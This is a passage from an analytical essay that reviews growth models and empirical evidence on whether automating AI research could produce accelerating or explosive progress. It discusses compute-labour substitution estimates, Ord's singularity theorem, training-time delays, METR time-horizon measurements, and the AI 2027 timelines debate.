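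Their result is a strong answer to the claim that an elasticity below one rules out explosive growth, but it is much weaker as a forecast. They assume that enough data eventually makes machines competitive at every task, which excludes Jones and Tonetti's case in which 3% of tasks always need people. For the version with capital, they also assume that all tasks are alike. The proof shows only that a singularity occurs at some finite date, which could be in 2050 or several centuries away.

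### Whether researchers can replace chips

A similar bottleneck could arise inside an AI company during a software intelligence explosion, because researchers test their ideas by training models on a limited stock of chips. If more or better thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments, a company with millions of automated researchers would have little useful work for most of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. They first work out what each possible value would mean for a company whose AI systems can do all of its researchers' work:

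- If σ is above one, software progress explodes when r is above one, as in the simple model without experiments.
- If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by labour's weight in research has to be above one. If labour counts for a third and compute for two-thirds, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below one, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

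They estimate σ from how companies responded to changing prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and a company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute use and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The paper estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, in two ways. The first treats raw compute as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute good substitutes. The second treats the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models as the input and gives a σ of −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers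 add nothing without extra experiments.

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how large a useful experiment has to be. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. If small experiments are as informative as they ever were, this suggests that compute can replace labour. But the largest models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so if useful experiments have to grow along with them, each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wages. Companies still shifted spending from staff towards compute, as they would if researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

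The second estimate also has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI used a third as much compute for research as for training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at a constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression's almost perfect fit mostly reflects how they constructed the data. They acknowledge that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

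The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data only from 2020 onwards, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be below one. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, σ falls to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions 0.89 does not meet the threshold for an explosion.

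A σ slightly below one might hardly matter. Jones and Tonetti's formula for unlimited tasks also applies here. If labour accounts for a third of research costs, unlimited AI labour with a σ of 0.89 would raise effective research effort by a factor of 25 to 30 before the shortage of chips stopped further gains. With a σ of 0.3, the largest possible gain would be about 19%. An elasticity of 0.89 would prevent infinite progress but still allow many years' worth of progress in a single year, so it is more useful to know roughly how large σ is than whether it exceeds one.

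AI companies have most of the data that would settle this. They should have records of how much compute each research team used each year, separate from training and serving customers, and how large its experiments were. They could also check how often results from small models hold up in large ones. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from models a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. If this ability stayed constant, it wouldn't change Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but AI researchers that kept improving at it could loosen the limit on their own progress.

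Randomised experiments would be better still, because companies choose staff and compute together and for many reasons besides price. A company could give comparable teams different compute budgets and measure how far extra researchers make up for fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu say they plan similar experiments. Until someone runs them, the question remains almost as open as it was before the two estimates.

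### Regulation, physical production and other obstacles

Even if an AI company solved its own bottleneck, the rest of the economy would have others. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth from AI and judge most of them unlikely to be decisive. They think the main open questions are how strictly governments would regulate AI, how much physical production would limit output, how valuable superhuman abilities would be and how fast automation could proceed. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it isn't justified.

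Regulation could create a weak link that better technology wouldn't remove. If the law requires a doctor to approve every prescription or a person to sit in every lorry, that task stays at human speed however capable AI becomes. The more of the surrounding work AI can do, the greater the reward for relaxing the rule, which puts pressure on governments to do so. Voters and professions that benefit from the rule would oppose this, and a growth model can't predict whether the rule would survive.

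Physical inputs are easier to quantify. Suppose land and other natural resources account for a tenth of output and can't increase at all, while everything else becomes unlimited. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, output could still rise tenfold, enough for almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. If σ is 0.3, the limit is about 2.7 times current output, or less than four years of such growth. A fixed input therefore limits how long explosive growth can last but may not prevent it from starting. Unlike land, factories, power stations and robots can be built, so they mainly affect how quickly the expansion could begin.

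Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, took the sceptical side in a 2023 debate with Besiroglu in the magazine Asterisk. He argued mainly that faster thinking doesn't speed up some parts of innovation. People have to build and test inventions in the physical world, get permission to sell them and persuade others to use them. Much of the knowledge this takes isn't written down anywhere, so AI systems can't simply read it. Besiroglu puts more weight on what would happen if AI could do everything human workers do, since such systems could also run the experiments and build the equipment.

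Clancy's argument is strong for the years in which AI can do most research but not the physical work around it. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of them in trials on patients. Even instant research would only cut the wait to six years. The number of new drugs could still multiply, because companies can run many trials at once, but only while they can find enough patients and doctors.

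## Delays, limits and how early acceleration could be detected

AI research also has waiting times, though they are much shorter than a six-year drug trial. A leading AI model takes about three months to train, so a better training method can't produce a better AI researcher until the next training run ends. The usual growth equations ignore this delay and treat software as improving continuously, with each tiny gain immediately speeding up the search for the next. Ord argues that the singularities in these models depend heavily on that assumption.

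### Faster than exponential but never vertical

With the standard equation for hyperbolic growth, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this isn't true of growth in general. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The time A needs to rise from its starting level, A₀, to infinity is therefore

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If f(A) is A^(1+B) with B above zero, this time is finite and the curve turns vertical. Ord's counterexample is

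dA/dt = A·log A

Here the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit, so A grows doubly exponentially and never reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, in equal steps of time.

Growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this equation to the hyperbola because it does not reach infinity in finite time. But few formulas give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and even A·(log A)² and A^1.001 produce one. Ord says the possibility would be little more than a footnote if AI really improved continuously.

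The exponent r in Ord's power-law equation equals 1 + λ − β. It differs from the returns to research effort, λ/β, although growth accelerates when either number is above one. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39 because β is almost exactly one. With the median values in Forethought's simulation, the returns to research effort are 1.2, but Ord's exponent is only 1.05.

### Ord's theorem about rounds of improvement

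Ord then treats progress as a series of rounds in which each AI system helps build its successor. The generation time is how long one round takes. If every round takes at least a month, only finitely many can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are.

His theorem says that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

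- The generation times shrink so quickly that their sum, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite.
- The gains from the rounds add up without bound.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the example of AI systems that do the research needed to double the speed of computers, and that run on those computers themselves. The first doubling takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year.

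If no doubling can take less than a month, the singularity disappears. After four years, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every month, so after five years they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start. Growth is exponential again, but it would be fast enough to overwhelm most institutions.

The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how dramatic a process would be for people living through it. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp his threshold is. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The lengths of the rounds have no finite sum, so there is no singularity, yet an A that starts at 1 has more than 600 digits after about two years. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. The process reaches a singularity after about 101 years, but A has gained only about 225 by year 90.

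Ord accepts that growth without a singularity could be dangerous, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into each year. His result mainly undermines forecasts that treat rising growth rates as a sign of a coming singularity. If AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would improve about 310-fold in a year without becoming infinite at any finite time. Falling doubling times aren't proof of a coming singularity either, because they can fall towards zero while every round of improvement still takes three months, provided that each round achieves more than the last.

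### Training runs that get shorter

Training is the most obvious reason for a minimum generation time. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider training time and computing power for experiments the two main bottlenecks, but argue that AI companies could work around both. If a new method trains an equally capable model with half the computation, a company can finish training in half the time instead of building a more capable model.

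Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow acceleration. Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve its training time, which takes a sixth doubling. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly, because one extra doubling is then a bigger share of the total. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. Adding one more delays the singularity from about 17 months after full automation to about 23.

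The note also simulates a more sudden case, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months the simulation takes to reach infinity.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
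| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times as long here, compared with 1.2 times in the gradual case. The effect is smaller in the gradual case because the company would have shortened its training runs as its research sped up. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs already take a month or less. However, some improvements need no new training run, such as making an existing model cheaper to run or giving it better tools.

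The simulated explosions still reach infinity because nothing in the simulation sets a minimum training time. Ten halvings would shorten a 90-day run to about two hours. Well before runs became that short, moving data between chips or checking the new model would probably take longer than the training. Ord expects such a minimum, and he seems right that no company could shorten training indefinitely.

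Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a continuous model. They change Jones's formula so that today's AI workforce depends on the software that existed D months ago:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·A(t−D)^λ

Existing software fixes the size of the workforce for the next D months. That workforce is finite, so A can't become infinite in that time, and the same reasoning applies to each later period of D months. Any fixed delay therefore prevents a singularity, whatever the returns to research effort. With a three-month delay and r at 1.39, growth eventually becomes doubly exponential, and the total number of doublings itself doubles about every 6.4 months. If software had improved a thousandfold by then, it would have improved about a millionfold 6.4 months later. The proof that a delay prevents a singularity assumes that every improvement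 in AI labour takes effect after the same delay, so it doesn't cover improvements that take effect immediately.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

A company with very short training runs could still have to wait for its research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that duplicating research doesn't increase output the way duplicating ordinary production does. A carmaker with twice as many workers, machines and buildings can at least make twice as many cars by doing everything twice. If two research teams do the same work, they produce the same idea twice, and the second copy is almost worthless.

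A second team helps only if someone can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Trammell calls the ability to do this parallelization technology and treats it as a separate input to progress. For example, engineers who want to make a robot factory more productive have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Without one, each round of tests has to wait for the last, however many engineers there are.

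The usual allowance for duplicated effort is much milder. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers still make progress about 4,000 times as fast. On Trammell's view, most of them might have nothing useful to do with current tools. Faster-thinking AI systems would still speed up the thinking in each round, but more copies of them might not.

Better tools would raise this limit, so Trammell predicts a delay rather than a permanent barrier. Its length would depend on how quickly the tools improve compared with how quickly the number of AI researchers grows. An explosion that starts with millions of AI researchers and today's research tools seems especially vulnerable to this delay.

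### What happens near the ceiling

Software can't improve forever. No program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top scientist. Forethought estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation. This estimate depends mostly on how much more efficient AI could become at learning than the human brain.

The largest item is that the brain may have far too little to learn from. It has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion seconds of experience in thirty years, whereas a common rule for language models recommends about 20 fragments of text for each adjustable number in the model. Davidson and Houlden estimate the resulting gain at between tenfold and 100,000-fold. They add smaller gains for better learning material, better learning algorithms and closer coordination between AI systems, among other factors. Multiplied together,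 the gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten beyond the brain, but Davidson and Houlden lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. For comparison, the largest historical gain they cite is a roughly hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. The ceiling could easily be much lower than they think.

Forecasts also depend on how growth slows before it reaches its ceiling. At the median values in Forethought's simulation, the steady fall in returns to research effort soon outweighs the slight initial acceleration. Halfway to the ceiling, counted in doublings, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. Three-quarters of the way there, each takes 62% longer, and at nine-tenths, each takes 4.6 times as long.

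Ord's illustration uses the S-shaped logistic curve:

dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A. When A is 1% of K, A still grows at 99% of its full rate. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, growth hardly slows during the first eight. So two forecasters could agree about where the ceiling is and still disagree about when progress will start to slow. Davidson and Houlden say their version could err in either direction.

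Ord expects progress to go through several phases if there is a minimum generation time and a limit to how good software can get. Progress is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI takes over and generation times fall. Once generation times reach their minimum, progress becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and it finally flattens out as software nears its limit. A forecaster might fit a hyperbola very well to the accelerating phase and still have no warning that the phase will end.

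The flattening could come long before AI systems reach the limits of intelligence if, for example, they lacked training data about things that people know but never write down. Ord also warns that a measurement can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system's reliability at a task rises to 100%, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but the system may be no better at anything else.

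AI companies could also deliberately limit acceleration by moving AI workers from improving AI to other research, such as safety. Li and colleagues find that moving a fixed share only delays the explosion. With Chan and colleagues' values, moving half of the workers would make the explosion take about 2.6 times as long. Growth would become exponential instead of explosive only if the share rose with capability, reaching 47% when software was ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it was a thousand times as good.

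### A range of dates instead of one

Discoveries arrive at unpredictable times, so even a correct growth equation wouldn't predict an exact date. Li and colleagues assume that ideas arrive at random, at an average rate proportional to A^B, and that each improves software by the same percentage. The threshold for an explosion is still r = 1, but the date of the singularity becomes a probability distribution. The table uses Chan and colleagues' B of 0.39 and their starting pace, at which software doubles every 4.5 months.

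| Improvement from each idea | Average months to the singularity | Range containing 90% of cases | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

Good and bad luck largely cancel out when progress consists of many small ideas. But if progress depends on a few breakthroughs, the date of transformative AI is very uncertain, even if the forecaster knows the growth equation perfectly.

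This uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If each idea doubles the quality of software, the standard deviation is always about 37% of the average time remaining. It is about seven months when the average is 19 months, and about a month and a half when the average is four. A forecaster who waits will have a smaller error in months, but less time to act. A government that needs twelve months to prepare, and wants a 95% chance of being ready, has to start while software quality is expected to take at least 5.6 months to double. In this example the expected doubling time is 4.5 months on the first day of full automation of AI research, so the government would need to start before then.

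Uncertainty about r, the returns to research effort, matters even more in the long run. Li and colleagues use a wide range of values for r, based on one published estimate, which gives a 74% chance that r is above one. If it is, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite because r could be so close to one that acceleration is almost imperceptible.

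### How many ideas it takes to notice

Someone watching an explosion begin would have to tell ideas that arrive ever faster from ideas that arrive at a steady average rate. Li and colleagues calculate how many ideas this takes. If each idea improves software by a fraction h, it raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = B·log(1 + h)

After k ideas, the logarithm of the rate is kℓ above its starting value, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly proportional to (kℓ)². Adding this up over n ideas gives a total proportional to n³ℓ². An observer who wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, and at most a 5% chance of missing a real acceleration, needs n³ℓ²/12 to reach 1.645², which gives

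n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

If B is 0.39 and each idea adds 10%, ℓ is 0.0372 and the observer needs about 29 ideas. If each idea adds 1%, ℓ is 0.00388 and the observer needs about 130. The formula is an approximation for small ideas, but the table gives exact numbers of ideas, with average times in months.

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Total improvement by then | Months elapsed | Months left |
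|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 | 1.7 |

If progress comes in small ideas, an observer can detect acceleration much earlier but has to count more ideas to do so. If it comes in large breakthroughs, the observer can't prove that progress is accelerating until the explosion is nearly over.

Slower acceleration is harder to detect. At the median values in Forethought's simulation, B is 0.05, and an observer would need about 113 ideas, each improving software by 10%, to detect the acceleration. By then, software would have improved more than 40,000-fold. But in that simulation r falls below one after roughly a 70-fold improvement, so the acceleration would end before anyone could confirm it this way. The initial eightfold jump in pace would be much easier to notice.

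Real observers would need more ideas than the formula gives, because Li and colleagues assume an observer with several advantages. This observer already knows the original rate of progress and exactly how quickly it would accelerate. The acceleration starts with the first idea on record, and the observer decides only once, after a number of ideas chosen in advance. Someone who checked after every idea would have many more chances to raise a false alarm. Li and colleagues think that not knowing the original rate would by itself raise the requirement by about 59%, to roughly 46 ideas of 10% each, but they haven't proved this. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

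Their observer also sees every idea at the moment it arrives. Outsiders see papers and product releases, often months later, and have to decide what counts as one idea. Li and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. The manuscripts were in 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI soon withdrew three of them because of a sign error. A faster flow of ideas could also come from new chips, in which case it would be weak evidence about whether software can accelerate by itself.

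Confirming that growth had accelerated wouldn't be enough to show whether the acceleration would continue. Whether a curve becomes vertical depends on its whole future course, so Ord regards returns measured over a limited period as only modest evidence. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. If those times stopped falling while each generation still improved AI by about the same percentage, growth would probably be settling into a fast exponential.

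## Whether AI capability trends are exponential or faster

Most forecasters track what finished AI systems can do, because outsiders can't count the ideas produced inside AI companies. They most often extrapolate METR's time horizon, which has doubled faster since about 2024 than it did before. Growth may have sped up once and then settled at a new steady rate, or it may still be speeding up. These two possibilities lead to similar forecasts for the next two years but very different ones after that.

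### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as passed or failed. It pays skilled professionals to do many of them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. For tasks without a usable time, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

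chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each system. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β), is much shorter. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, it is about 70 minutes.

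A main contributor to the original time-horizon paper warned in a January 2026 METR post that people overstate the precision of these numbers and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. A 12-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI system can work alone. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person. The human times used to measure difficulty also come from people with little background on the task, like new hires, so an experienced employee might need far less time.

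A system succeeds about half the time overall at tasks of the stated length, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR first estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

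### Doubling times by period

METR's original paper, from March 2025, estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, for models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend using a new, larger set of tasks with more long ones. The table gives the doubling time in days for each set, with 95% ranges where METR reports them.

| Models included | Earlier set of 170 tasks | Current set of 228 tasks |
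|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time falls with each later starting date. This is consistent with steady acceleration, but a single increase in the growth rate would produce the same pattern because the periods overlap. If the horizon had doubled every 200 days until the end of 2023 and every 90 days since, a line fitted to all the data from 2023 onward would give a doubling time between the two.

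The choice of tasks matters almost as much as the choice of period. With the new set of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems hadn't changed. METR thinks the new set is better, but says it probably measures a slightly different mix of difficulty.

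METR then found that its fitting procedure had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. For a system that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the penalty exaggerated the horizons of the best systems. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting this had lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, which would lengthen them only a little because a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling.

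### Why the measurements fail above 16 hours

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system usually fails, but the best systems now pass most of METR's tasks. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Estimates above 16 hours depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length, and METR calls them unreliable.

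The estimates had become uncertain even below that limit. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate after the correction was 11 hours and 59 minutes. On METR's private tasks alone, the estimate falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes, largely because the model did very well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

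Opus 4.6's mistakes on very easy tasks also distort its score. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the results were better. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, as it should with better results.

Errors in the human task times add to the problem. METR thinks about 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which would make the best systems look better than they are. One attempt to correct for this reduced those systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

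METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added to the tracker in May 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the 95% range as 8.5 to 55 hours and says only five tasks in the set were that long.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Its full title adds that the capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

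AI systems did less well on open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a trend measured on such tasks probably overstates progress on other tasks.

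### One change of slope or continuing acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubled about every seven and a half months before April 2024 and has doubled every four months since. This agrees well with METR's figures, but partly because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

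Growth is super-exponential, as defined here, only if the growth rate keeps rising, so a single change of slope doesn't qualify. A forecaster who sees one break should extrapolate the new rate as an ordinary exponential, while one who expects the rate to keep rising should treat even the new rate as too slow. Garfinkel's example of an economy that accelerates only once shows how easily a forecaster fitting a curve can mistake a single acceleration for a continuing one.

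Epoch AI's later data, which run to September 2026, favour a single break. The index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of a further speed-up in the public models as a group. However, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon only if Naam's rule still holds for much more capable systems.

METR also found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This result is less informative than it sounds, because the test used models released up to March 2025, and much of the faster growth came later.

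The best evidence for a second break comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR found that Anthropic's internal index of capability rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as a one-off step, but argues that the internal ones can't. How much of this speed-up AI caused is a separate question. Two breaks within two years would suggest continuing acceleration more strongly than one does, but two are still very few to infer a law from.

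### From twelve hours to a working year

In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. For AI to complete tasks that take a person 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, that horizon would have to grow 167-fold, or double about 7.4 times. The table compares when this would happen under three steady doubling times and under a curve on which the first doubling takes 120 days and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before.

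| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 | Days to reach 2,000 hours | Date reached | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 24 hours | 1,530 | April 2030 | never |
| 131 days | 36 hours | 970 | September 2028 | never |
| 89 days | 62 hours | 660 | November 2027 | never |
| 120 days, then 10% shorter each time | 42 hours | 650 | November 2027 | May 2029 |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity after

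120 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 120 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,200 days

The accelerating curve reaches 2,000 hours, or about one working year, within about ten days of when the steady 89-day trend does. After 1,000 days, the steady trend gives a horizon of about 15 working years, while the accelerating curve gives nearly 800. The choice between them therefore matters only for tasks much longer than a working year.

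GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, allows a rough test. If its horizon is about 40 hours, the 207-day trend was too slow and the 89-day trend too fast. The accelerating curve and a steady 131-day trend both come close. They differ by six hours, far less than the uncertainty in either measurement, and the November figures use different tasks. If the horizon doubles every 110 days from 40 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours in about 620 days, or around May 2028.

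### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, popularized the accelerating curve. It describes AI systems automating coding and then AI research within about two years. In one version of the forecast behind it, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the previous one, as in the last row of the table.

The AI Futures Project preferred this curve because, as its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, it expects AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. No finite time horizon could describe such a system, so the trend has to reach infinity at some point, which an exponential never does.

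The blogger titotal published a long critique in 2025, arguing that neither theory nor data gave much support to this particular curve. A further objection was that the curve makes the date of automation depend too little on what AI can already do. With the numbers above, the accelerating curve takes a system from a 12-hour horizon to 2,000 hours in 650 days. Starting from a one-minute horizon would take about 1,000 days, and starting from a thousandth of a second would take about 1,160. A nearly useless system would therefore need only about a year and a half more than one of the best in the world, which means that most of the forecast's conclusion comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

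The authors corrected some errors but kept a super-exponential curve as their main case. Their argument shows that an exponential will eventually fail to describe the time horizon, but not when, or that each doubling will be 10% shorter until then. An infinite horizon might also mean little, as Ord warns about measurements in general. For example, a system that completed 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon but no 80% horizon.

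In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new version relates the horizon to "effective compute" (the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software) rather than directly to the date. The trend can therefore slow if companies buy chips more slowly, or speed up if AI accelerates research. Users can also choose an exponential curve or a slower one.

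The replacement model moved its authors' median date for full automation of coding three to five years later. They say better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did, mainly because they now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Their account seems honest, and it is a good reason to distrust any single date from a model of this kind.

### Coding speed-up and revenue as alternatives

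Forecasting automation from time horizons requires knowing how long a horizon is enough. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought this required from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though he has no measurement that establishes the right threshold. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

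Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this one of the method's two "huge weaknesses", since it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough. The other weakness is that people disagree strongly about how super-exponential the trend is. In August 2026 they therefore added two more ways to estimate the date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on AI companies' revenue.

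They prefer the first, which assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, the quantity is 1. Kokotajlo thinks this was roughly true in August, that the quantity doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, at which it would be 19. The time needed is then

log₂(19/1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. The target is easier to justify than a time horizon, but today's value isn't. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated four times in a survey, and they may well be too optimistic. Starting at 1.2 instead of 2 would move the date to about May 2029.

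The AI Futures Project included a simple revenue extrapolation in its 2025 model. Leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that continued, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project admitted there was "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off, but gave it some weight because AI might in principle do any kind of work.

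All three methods give similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement is limited evidence, however, because the same three people chose the thresholds and many of the other inputs. Their overall medians for an Automated Coder are November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that companies go as fast as the technology allows. Lifland's 90th percentile is 2070.

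### Real work inside AI companies

Naam argues that these extrapolations start from the wrong data. He finds that AI at Google completes 80% of real tasks that take about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is about 16 minutes, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from Epoch's index are 33 times as long as those he finds at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and the original *AI 2027* curve overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

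Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam says an expert on the project might be up to ten times as fast. That still leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Real work also involves vague goals, unfamiliar systems and results that are hard to check, and METR has found that AI does worse under such conditions.

A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the shape of the curve. At four months per doubling, even a 100-fold gap would add only a little over two years. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied.

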